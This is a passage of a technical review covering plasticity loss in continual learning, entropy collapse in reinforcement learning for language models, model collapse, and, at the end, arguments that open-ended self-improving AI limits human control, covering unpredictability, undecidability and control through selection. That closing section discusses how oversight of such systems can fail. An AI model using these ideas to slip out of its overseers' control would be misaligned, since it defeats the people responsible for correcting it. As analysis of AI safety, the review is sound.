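Here h is the unit's output and w₁ to wₙ are its outgoing weights. Suppose a unit has a utility of 0.1, an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. Its current contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3, so its utility rises to 0.099 + 0.003 = 0.102. A unit that outputs nothing, or whose output hardly affects later units, ends up with a utility near zero.

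At set intervals, the method gives the unit with the lowest utility in each layer new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change the network's output. The zero outgoing weights also give the new unit a utility of zero, so the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

The replacement rate, ρ, determines how often units are replaced. In one experiment, ρ was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, which gives 0.00512 replacements per update, or about one unit every 200 updates. The rest of the learning happens through gradient descent.

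Dohare and colleagues compare replacing units in a network to variation and selection in evolution. The new weights are blind variation, since they aren't chosen to suit the current task, but the choice of which unit to replace is guided.

On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation maintained plasticity and outperformed every other method tested. Starting with a new network for each task would have been almost as accurate, but slower. On the 5,000th task, a new network needed about 125 passes through the images to reach its best accuracy, compared with ten for continual backpropagation.

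Plasticity, the ability to keep learning, is easy to preserve alone without fresh randomness. A program could save the network's initial weights and restore them before every task. The network would then start each task as able to learn as it was at the beginning, but it would lose everything it had learned. It is harder to preserve plasticity while keeping what is useful from earlier tasks.

### Adding classes and walking on changing ground

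The second image test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The network began with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. Because the task gets harder with each addition, Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it increasingly reduced the network's accuracy. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed this loss and reached a final accuracy of 76.13%.

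They also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward. The robot was rewarded for distance and penalised for large movements. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every two million time steps, so it had to keep relearning how to walk. Across 100 runs, ordinary PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. PPO with continual backpropagation lost little or no plasticity.

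In another experiment, the friction stayed constant. With ordinary PPO, the ant improved for about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. With continual backpropagation, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps. Earlier researchers would probably have missed the collapse because such experiments typically stop at three million steps.

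Part of the gap in the ant experiments came from the settings of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Ordinary PPO used Adam's default settings, which sometimes produced very large updates, while every other method in the comparison used better settings. With those better settings, PPO still declined, but much less severely. Continual backpropagation also used L2 regularization, because without it the results depended too much on the exact settings.

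### Shrinking the weights without adding noise

L2 regularization adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In its simplest form, every update also shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction. This shrinkage comes from the gradient of the penalty and involves no random numbers.

In Dohare and colleagues' experiments on Continual ImageNet, L2 regularization kept improving the network's performance over at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, which replaces some units with randomly initialized ones, did better still, so random replacement helped there but wasn't necessary to avoid a decline in performance. Their abstract, however, says that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely.

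L2 regularization worked less well on other tasks. On the scrambled digits, it kept the weights small, but units kept dying and performance still fell. On CIFAR-100, the network that lost plasticity was already using L2 regularization. With L2 regularization, the ant largely coped with changing friction. When the friction was constant, however, the penalty kept the weights too small for the agent to settle into good behaviour, and with a weaker penalty its performance deteriorated. A simulated two-legged walker got worse over time even with L2 regularization.

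Adding noise, like shrinking the weights, is only sometimes enough. Shrink and Perturb, which combines L2 regularization with small random changes to all the weights, almost entirely prevented the decline on scrambled digits. On CIFAR-100 it only reduced the decline, and on the ant task it was not much better than L2 regularization alone. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, also hurt performance on the scrambled digits. The more often it switched units off, the faster and more sharply performance fell. ReDo, another method that resets inactive units, did worse on the ant task than L2 regularization without resets, although the researchers call this comparison preliminary. If a lack of randomness were the main problem, all these methods should have helped. Which units or weights a method changes seems to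 matter more.

### Returning to the starting weights

One weakness of L2 regularization is that it pulls all unused weights towards the same value, zero. Units whose weights are all zero are identical, and gradient descent can't make them differ. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, avoid this by pulling each weight back towards the value it had at the start of training. Their method, L2 Init, minimises

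loss + λ · [(θ₁ − s₁)² + … + (θₙ − sₙ)²]

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, sᵢ is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose a unit started with incoming weights of 0.3 and −0.2 and died when they had drifted to −2 and −1.5. The loss no longer affects these weights, so L2 regularization would move both to zero, while L2 Init returns them to 0.3 and −0.2. Weights that matter for the current task stay where they are useful, because the loss pulls them more strongly than the penalty does.

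Kumar and colleagues tested this on five series of image tasks, with ten runs each. One used scrambled digits, one was a shorter version of Continual ImageNet, and two required the network to memorise random labels. The fifth, 5+1 CIFAR, alternated between tasks with five classes of object and tasks with one.

L2 Init did at least as well as continual backpropagation on four of the five series and was among the three best methods on all five. Ordinary L2 regularization lost a lot of plasticity on both random-label series and on 5+1 CIFAR. The L2 Init result is the most direct evidence against the need for fresh random resets, because it compares a method without them to continual backpropagation. But the networks were small, with 100 units in each fully connected hidden layer, and the series had at most 500 tasks. The comparison also didn't include reinforcement learning, where continual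 backpropagation had its clearest advantage over L2 regularization.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a version of L2 Init that drew new random target weights at every step. It did much worse than the original and lost plasticity on the random-label digits and on 5+1 CIFAR. A likely reason is that the random targets average to zero over many steps, so this version behaves like ordinary L2 regularization with added noise. L2 Init's fixed target preserves the same differences among the weights throughout training, and here that lasting variation was more useful than continually drawing new targets.

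### Units that can't die

Another way to keep a unit alive is to change how it responds to its input. A ReLU dies because its output is flat for every negative input, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado, 2024) replaces each ReLU with a pair of outputs, sin z and cos z, where z is the unit's total input. Their slopes are cos z and −sin z. Since cos² z + sin² z = 1, at least one slope always has a magnitude of 0.7 or more.

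The researchers chose this design because linear models don't lose plasticity. They proved that, with enough steps per task and some technical conditions, a linear model can learn each new task however many others came before it, because each task has a single best solution and training can't get stuck before reaching it. But linear models are too simple for most problems. At any input, either the sine or the cosine stays within about 0.05 of a straight line over a range of π/4 on either side. The network can therefore learn curved patterns while keeping some of the behaviour of a linear one. The proof that plasticity lasts covers linear models and a special kind of deep linear network, but not the network with sines and cosines.

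Such a network memorised random labels for handwritten digits through 100 successive tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues then used it in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on three collections of photographs. Half the labels were wrong at first, and the errors disappeared gradually over ten tasks. The network was always among the most accurate at the end, with only about half as many weights as the ReLU version. However, it tended to memorise its training data without strong regularization. The researchers compared it with ReDo, L2 Init, and Shrink and Perturb, but not with continual backpropagation.

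Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, made a smaller change. Their Smooth-Leaky unit resembles a ReLU but still has a slope when its input is negative:

f(x) = αx + (1 − α) · x · σ(cx/p)

The unit's slope is 1 for large positive inputs and α for large negative inputs. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c and p control how gradually the unit changes from one slope to the other. Related units with a constant slope for negative inputs worked best when that slope was between about 0.6 and 0.9. Smaller slopes left more units inactive, and larger slopes made training unstable.

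Lillo and Cheney also tested a randomized version, which draws a new α every time the network processes data during training. They used the same five kinds of series as Kumar and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks in five runs.

| Series | ReLU | Smooth-Leaky | Randomized Smooth-Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 78.9% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Random labels, digits | 20.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
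| Random labels, photographs | 25.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 5+1 CIFAR | 4.8% | 49.9% | 57.0% |
| Continual ImageNet | 73.7% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

Random slopes helped a little on most series and by seven points on 5+1 CIFAR, but the fixed-slope version achieved at least 86% of the improvement over ReLU on every series. Of two older kinds of unit, the one with random negative slopes beat the one with a fixed slope on two series and lost on three.

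These averages reflect both how well a network learns in general and how long it keeps learning, so they don't isolate plasticity. The comparison also covers only different kinds of unit and leaves out methods that reset units.

### AdamO and evenly stretched signals

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) traces several causes of lost plasticity to one geometric problem. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the signal in some directions and shrinks it in others by factors called the matrix's singular values. If one direction is stretched a hundred times as much as another, training steps small enough to be safe in the first will make almost no progress in the second.

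Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a penalty for each layer:

(σ₁² − 1)² + … + (σₙ² − 1)²

where σ₁ to σₙ are the layer's singular values. If a layer has singular values of 2 and 0.1, its penalty is 9 + 0.98 = 9.98. Two values of 1 give a penalty of zero, which means that the layer passes on signals without stretching or shrinking them. L2 regularization, by contrast, pushes every singular value towards zero, including those that are already too small.

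The penalty also pushes the units' incoming weight vectors toward right angles with each other, as far as the number of units allows. Because it acts directly on the weights, it can still change those of a dead unit that gets no gradient from the task. When training changes the weights of active units, the penalty turns the dead unit's weights to keep them at right angles to the others, which may reactivate the unit. Rosseau and colleagues found that this reduced or reversed the build-up of inactive units, though they don't claim it will reactivate every one.

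AdamO applies Adam to the task's gradient and makes the penalty's correction separately, so that one doesn't distort the other. It took a few percent more time and 4–5% more memory than Adam.

The researchers ran it eight times on each of three series of image tasks:

| Series | Tasks | Passes through the data per task |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled pixels | 1,000 | 40 |
| Random labels | 200 | 256 |
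| Shuffled class labels | 1,000 | 40 |

They also trained game-playing agents with PPO. One agent cycled 20 times through four simplified Atari games, for 1.2 billion steps in total, and the meaning of its input channels changed with each new game. In these experiments, AdamO or a closely related version kept learning and matched or beat the other methods, though its lead was narrow on the shuffled class labels. A trial with a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, gave encouraging but preliminary results.

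Rosseau and colleagues also tested ReDo, L2 Init and two methods that control the size of the weights, but not continual backpropagation, the algorithm from the work they cite by Dohare and colleagues. Their results therefore show that a network can remain plastic over a thousand tasks without random resets, but not that AdamO is better than random resets at their best.

AdamO supports claim A if the candidates are the units of a network, because it works by keeping the units' weights different. But it creates those differences by calculation, which counts against the claim that a network needs a continual supply of random variation.

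### Random starting weights and random batches

All these networks started with random weights, and nearly all trained on random batches. The simulated robots and game-playing agents also chose their actions partly at random. The experiments are therefore evidence that fresh random resets aren't necessary, but they don't show that a network can keep learning with no randomness at all.

L2 Init depends on its random starting weights more than most methods do, because it keeps pulling the network back toward them. Those weights may provide variety that the method preserves and reuses. Random batches could also move a network out of some positions where it would otherwise get stuck, though they can't make identical units differ.

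A network learning a single task does not seem to need random starting weights. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, set the starting weights by a fixed rule that uses only zeros and ones, apart from a scaling factor. Standard image classifiers trained about as well from these weights as from random ones. To test whether continual learning can also work without randomness, someone would have to combine fixed starting weights like these with a fixed order of examples and a method such as AdamO, then train the network on thousands of tasks.

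Even continual backpropagation can run deterministically with a fixed seed, and there is no reason to expect it to perform worse that way. It is still uncertain whether the weights and batches need the irregularity of random numbers or whether a simple, orderly pattern would be enough.

### When tasks change gradually

Most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one unrelated task to another. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abruptness itself causes part of the loss of plasticity. They inserted intermediate stages between tasks in several ways. For scrambled pictures, they blended the old arrangement of pixels into the new one. For random labels, they first made the old labels less definite, until every label was equally likely, and then gradually introduced the new ones. A more general method mixes examples from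 both tasks, so that a quarter of the way through the change, a network training on 1,000 examples would use 750 from the old task and 250 from the new one.

Across four kinds of task, including two with text, plasticity loss was much less severe when the task changed gradually. Liu and Mou explain this by imagining the training loss as a landscape with many valleys. A sudden change of task can leave the network in a poor valley of the new landscape. If the landscape changes slowly, the network can follow the floor of its valley as the valley moves.

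Under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent with no added noise can provably follow a valley in the loss landscape as the landscape changes in small steps. However, the proof assumes that each change only bends or stretches the landscape, so the floor of the valley never rises. Following a valley like this would preserve the network's performance, but it wouldn't lead it to a deeper valley elsewhere.

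Some of the apparent need for random resets may therefore come from how researchers designed their tests. But gradual change doesn't always prevent the problem. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks with just five hidden units on a problem in which one part of the input changed at a time. Over three million examples, the error fell and then rose for all six kinds of unit they tried. The ant's performance also collapsed on ground that never changed, although its own changing behaviour kept altering the data it learned from.

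## Loss of variety in language models

A network that keeps its plasticity can still run out of things to learn from if it always produces the same output. Training language models on their own answers can bring them close to this state.

### Learning from a group of answers

Developers often improve a model's mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model draws several answers to each question, often eight, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. GRPO, the usual alternative to evolution strategies, decides which answers to make more likely by comparing each one with its group. An answer with reward r gets the score

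A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

If all eight answers are identical, every reward equals the mean, so r − mean is always zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, even if its answer is wrong. This is another case of zero covariance in the Price equation. Eight different answers that are all wrong have the same effect, because the model learns only from differences in reward. REINFORCE, an older method, uses the reward itself as the score, so it would make eight identical correct answers even more likely, but this would only make the model surer of what it already does.

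This kind of learning therefore depends on variation, as stated in claim A. The variation doesn't have to be random, since a program could list a model's eight most probable answers instead of sampling eight at random.

### How fast entropy falls

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For the choice of one word it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible words. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99% chance of one word and 1% of another gives 0.06. The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of choices, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

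Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics or coding. When they did nothing to prevent it, entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

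Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted all their runs of this kind:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Accuracy rises linearly as the effective number of choices, exp(H), falls. With made-up constants of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with an entropy of 0.69 scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the score is b − a = 0.5. Entropy can't fall any further, so the formula implies that accuracy can't rise any further. For one family of models, the researchers fitted a and b to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

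This is good evidence that the two quantities move together, but weaker evidence that lost entropy causes the ceiling. Both change quickly at first and then level off, and two such quantities will often fit a smooth curve whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues note that entropy behaved differently in other projects, which used other models or trained on answers the current model hadn't written.

Some of the fall in entropy comes from how training limits changes in probability, not from learning what is correct. Many training methods stop pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by about 20% since the model wrote the answer. The probability of one word in a correct answer can then rise from 1% to only 1.2%, while that of another can rise from 80% to 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain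 conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy even if the rewards are random, and that the limit on decreases raises it.

### Keeping entropy up

Suppose a model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. If the common word tends to lead to correct answers, training makes it even more common and entropy falls. If the rare word does, entropy rises at first. For a simplified model, Cui and colleagues prove that each step changes entropy by roughly

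−η · Cov(ln p, A)

where η is the step size, p is a word's probability and A is its score. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because the words the model already favoured were usually the better ones.

One way to preserve variety is to reward the model for high entropy. Small bonuses made little difference, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

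Cui and colleagues had more success by restraining only the words with the highest covariance. In the first step of training one model, the top 0.2% of words had an average covariance of about 3.1, compared with 0.003 for all words. These figures imply that the average would be slightly negative without the top 0.2%. Their Clip-Cov method skips the update for a few high-covariance words, chosen at random, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of high-covariance words. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

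| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The bonus kept entropy up without raising accuracy, so accuracy must depend on more than the amount of variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report of practical experience with such training, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them, and in other runs low entropy was productive.

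Researchers disagree about whether low entropy is harmful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some teams improved their models by deliberately minimising entropy, and asks whether entropy affects performance directly. Low entropy may have other drawbacks, however. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

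### Whether training adds abilities

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance is about 92% in 256 tries. The score for one try measures how reliable a model is, while the score for many tries measures how many problems it can solve at all.

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on one try, on average, but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average chance of solving a problem on one try rises from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

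Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern by comparing models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the versions from before that training. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | One try | 256 tries |
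|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell only slightly. The next 300 steps raised the score for one try by 3.2 points and lowered the score for 256 tries by 4.4 points. On an easier benchmark, the score for 256 tries had risen by a point after 150 steps but later fell below its starting level.

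A base model given enough tries could reach some correct answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one competition. They found valid reasoning in five of the base model's six clear cases. The same pattern appeared in coding problems, where an incorrect program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

On that competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but do not add new ones. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both had many tries, so low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Training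 on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, increased the range of problems the model could solve.

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer while trying to keep entropy up, supports the opposite view. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL's coverage kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike those in its training, but levelled off on others. It concludes that how much a model narrows depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

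Training might create abilities by making a model's existing skills more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn to solve complex problems by getting better at simpler sub-tasks. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem on about 3% of tries. If each step becomes 95% reliable, it solves the problem on about 60% of tries. With more steps, a problem could go from practically impossible to routine. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because a base model would produce almost any solution given an astronomical number of tries.

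Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found evidence for both sides within the same training runs. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. A few of these changes were probably luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the average score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries.

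Their explanation is that most training effort goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the model will almost certainly solve that problem in 256 tries, so more training on it can't raise the many-try score and may make the model's answers less varied. Chen and colleagues therefore tried updating the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, from which GRPO would have learned nothing. The updates could only make those wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. The model's score for 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

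Training is most likely to erase solutions to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. Training therefore seldom reinforces the solution, while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that sharpening is safest where correct answers are already common, and proposes keeping the base model's probabilities for prompts where correct answers are rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of training problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

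Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw no narrowing in a model with one billion weights trained on school arithmetic. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. But they measured the 256-try score on only 128 problems, so the second rise amounts to three problems. The earliest version they compared had already trained for 200 steps, so any narrowing before then wouldn't show up.

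The 2026 studies support the claim that prolonged training on problems a model can already solve tends to reduce coverage, but they leave little support for the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a model already does. This kind of training resembles selection without mutation, which can only spread the best type already present. However, a language model can also combine familiar steps in new ways, and nobody has shown how much it can improve by doing so.

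### Training on a model's own output

A checker adds information the model doesn't have, namely which answers are correct. If developers instead train each new model on everything the previous one wrote, nothing selects the better outputs, and chance alone can destroy variety.

The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Draw M numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw M numbers from the new curve and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the mean of a sample lies closer to its members than the true mean does. The expected variance after each round is therefore

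(M − 1)/M × the previous variance

With M = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Even this figure overstates how much variance a typical chain of samples keeps, because a few chains that keep more by chance raise the average. A typical chain keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical chain still falls to about 36%. The mean also wanders away from its original value, since nothing pulls it back. These random changes are analogous to genetic drift in biology.

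Rare items disappear first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 100 sentences has a 90% chance of missing it. A model that copied the frequencies in a sample without the phrase would never use it.

Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* became its best-known demonstration. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the models got worse over successive generations.

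Developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurred when they added each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data.

The bell curve shows why this works. If each round fits the curve to every number drawn so far, including the original 100, the expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The losses shrink so quickly that they never total more than about 1.6%, however many rounds follow. The old data acts like an archive, but it only preserves the original variety and doesn't make the curve a better fit to anything new.

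Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list at least four meanings, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few kinds. They leave open what happens when people filter the generated data, which would bring back selection, or when a model produces its data without random sampling.

The bell curve example is evidence against the idea that random error alone keeps a system varied. Sampling errors alter each generation, but without selection or new data they mostly erase differences.

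### How alike different models are

Combining several models could restore variety, but only if they differ from each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot. Their main results cover 25 models, each answering every request 50 times. They used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and random pairs of answers to different requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

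In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, was 0.81. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Models from different companies also shared phrases.

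In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other in topic and format. They collected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Answers in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be, so it is hard to judge how unusual the models are.

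The two teams also disagree about the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant comparison, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of those that offered only one metaphor. They also tested 11 other topics, chosen in advance, and answers about time were among the least varied of the 12. The models clearly favour one metaphor for time, but this example probably exaggerates how uniform their answers are in general.

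Rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied, so models can produce some alternatives that they rarely offer by default. In a search that uses language models to propose changes, adding models may therefore bring less new variety than their number suggests, and rewording the request to one model may bring more.

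## Arguments that open-ended improvement limits control

Some researchers argue that people can't keep full control of a system that goes on improving. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Lasting improvement needs variation that the system's makers did not specify.
2. Nobody can fully predict variation that nobody specified.
3. Nobody can fully control what they can't fully predict.
4. Therefore nobody can fully control a system that keeps improving.

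The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only full control. People also lack full control of bicycles and still use them. The argument matters only if the loss of control is large or leads to harm that people can't undo.

### What "unspecified" means

Premise 1 resembles claim A, that open-ended improvement needs some variation. It doesn't depend on claim B, that the variation must be random or blind, or on claim C, that it must come from error. For example, when a language model edits a program, its changes are informed and deliberate, but the developers haven't specified them.

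A programmer who writes ten designs and has a computer pick the best has specified all the variation, and improvement stops at the best of the ten. If she instead writes a rule that lists every possible program, as Levin's search does, she has specified the rule without seeing most of the programs. Premise 1 is therefore plausible if "specified" means that someone has examined the candidates, but false if writing the rule that generates them also counts.

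On the plausible reading, premise 1 may not depend on claim A. If developers already knew the better design, they could build it directly, so they need open-ended improvement only to reach designs they don't know. This applies to a learner that calculates one new version at a time as well as to a population. Developers therefore can't avoid the argument's conclusion by removing random numbers and copying errors, although doing so lets them replay a run.

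### Predicting what nobody specified

*Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why people often have to run even a deterministic program to learn what it will do. A reader can tell what a simple if-then rule will do from its code, but a cryptographic hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that one has to run it to learn the output. Most programs fall in between, so a reader can predict some of their behavior from the code but not all of it. Running a copy in advance gives an accurate forecast only if the copy receives the same inputs as the original, which is unlikely if the system deals with customers or markets.

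In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) derive unpredictability from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Under common measures of loss, an observer who has stopped learning will always give some later artifacts a lower probability than earlier ones.

This doesn't show how much harder prediction becomes. Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts has this expected loss on artifact T:

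ℓ(t, T) = 0.5 − 0.01 · t/T

The loss rises with T when t is fixed, so the system is novel, and falls with t when T is fixed, so the system is learnable. Yet the loss always stays between 0.49 and 0.5. If it is the negative logarithm of a probability, the observer typically gives the artifact that appears a probability of about 61%, however far ahead it lies. The derivation also concerns an observer who has stopped watching, whereas one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact.

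Surprises don't have to be harmful, either. A program that kept inventing knitting patterns could surprise people forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues define harm separately from loss, and call an artifact acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows, is below a threshold. They warn that later artifacts may exceed the threshold even if earlier ones didn't. This can happen, but the definition of open-endedness doesn't imply that it will. They acknowledge the same gap for alignment (agreement with human values), which needs its own measure.

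Premise 2 is therefore true of the details of what an open-ended system produces, but whether anyone can predict its harmful outcomes depends on the system.

### The undecidability result

A question is undecidable if no single program can answer every instance of it correctly. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the answer is "runs forever", and runs forever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

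Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil argue in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. They consider systems whose steps a computer can calculate, and treat open-endedness as lasting growth in complexity, using a measure that counts random strings as simple. They argue that if a system's development is decidable, there is a limit to how its complexity can grow. A system without that limit must be undecidable, so no general method can predict its course.

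The result supports premise 2 without relying on chance or error, since even a deterministic system can be undecidable. But it rules out only a method that answers every question about the system's entire future. A supervisor can still learn what a deterministic system will do in its next million steps by running a copy with the same inputs. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever send an email, but a supervisor who keeps the computer off every network knows that no email will get out. Programmers can also prove properties of particular programs, especially programs written with a proof in mind.

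Complexity that grows forever also requires unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so every question about its future is decidable in principle if its inputs are known, although working through the states could take longer than the universe will last. The result doesn't automatically apply to systems that are open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because this measure of complexity doesn't depend on an observer.

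### Control through selection

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, because it is possible to control an outcome without predicting its causes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting the weather, because it responds to the temperature as it changes. A plant breeder can make the next generation taller on average by choosing which plants leave seed, even if she doesn't know which mutations will occur.

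*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of dogs. Wolves evolved without regard for human interests, but people turned them into friendly, useful dogs by breeding them for docility. Breeders have also produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. The products of an open-ended process can therefore respond very well to later shaping. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in to solve.

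The difference may be that a fox breeder sees each animal before deciding whether it will reproduce, which nobody could do with bees or toads once they were living in the wild. Selection gives people control only while they decide which candidates get copied and can recognise a bad one before it does serious harm.

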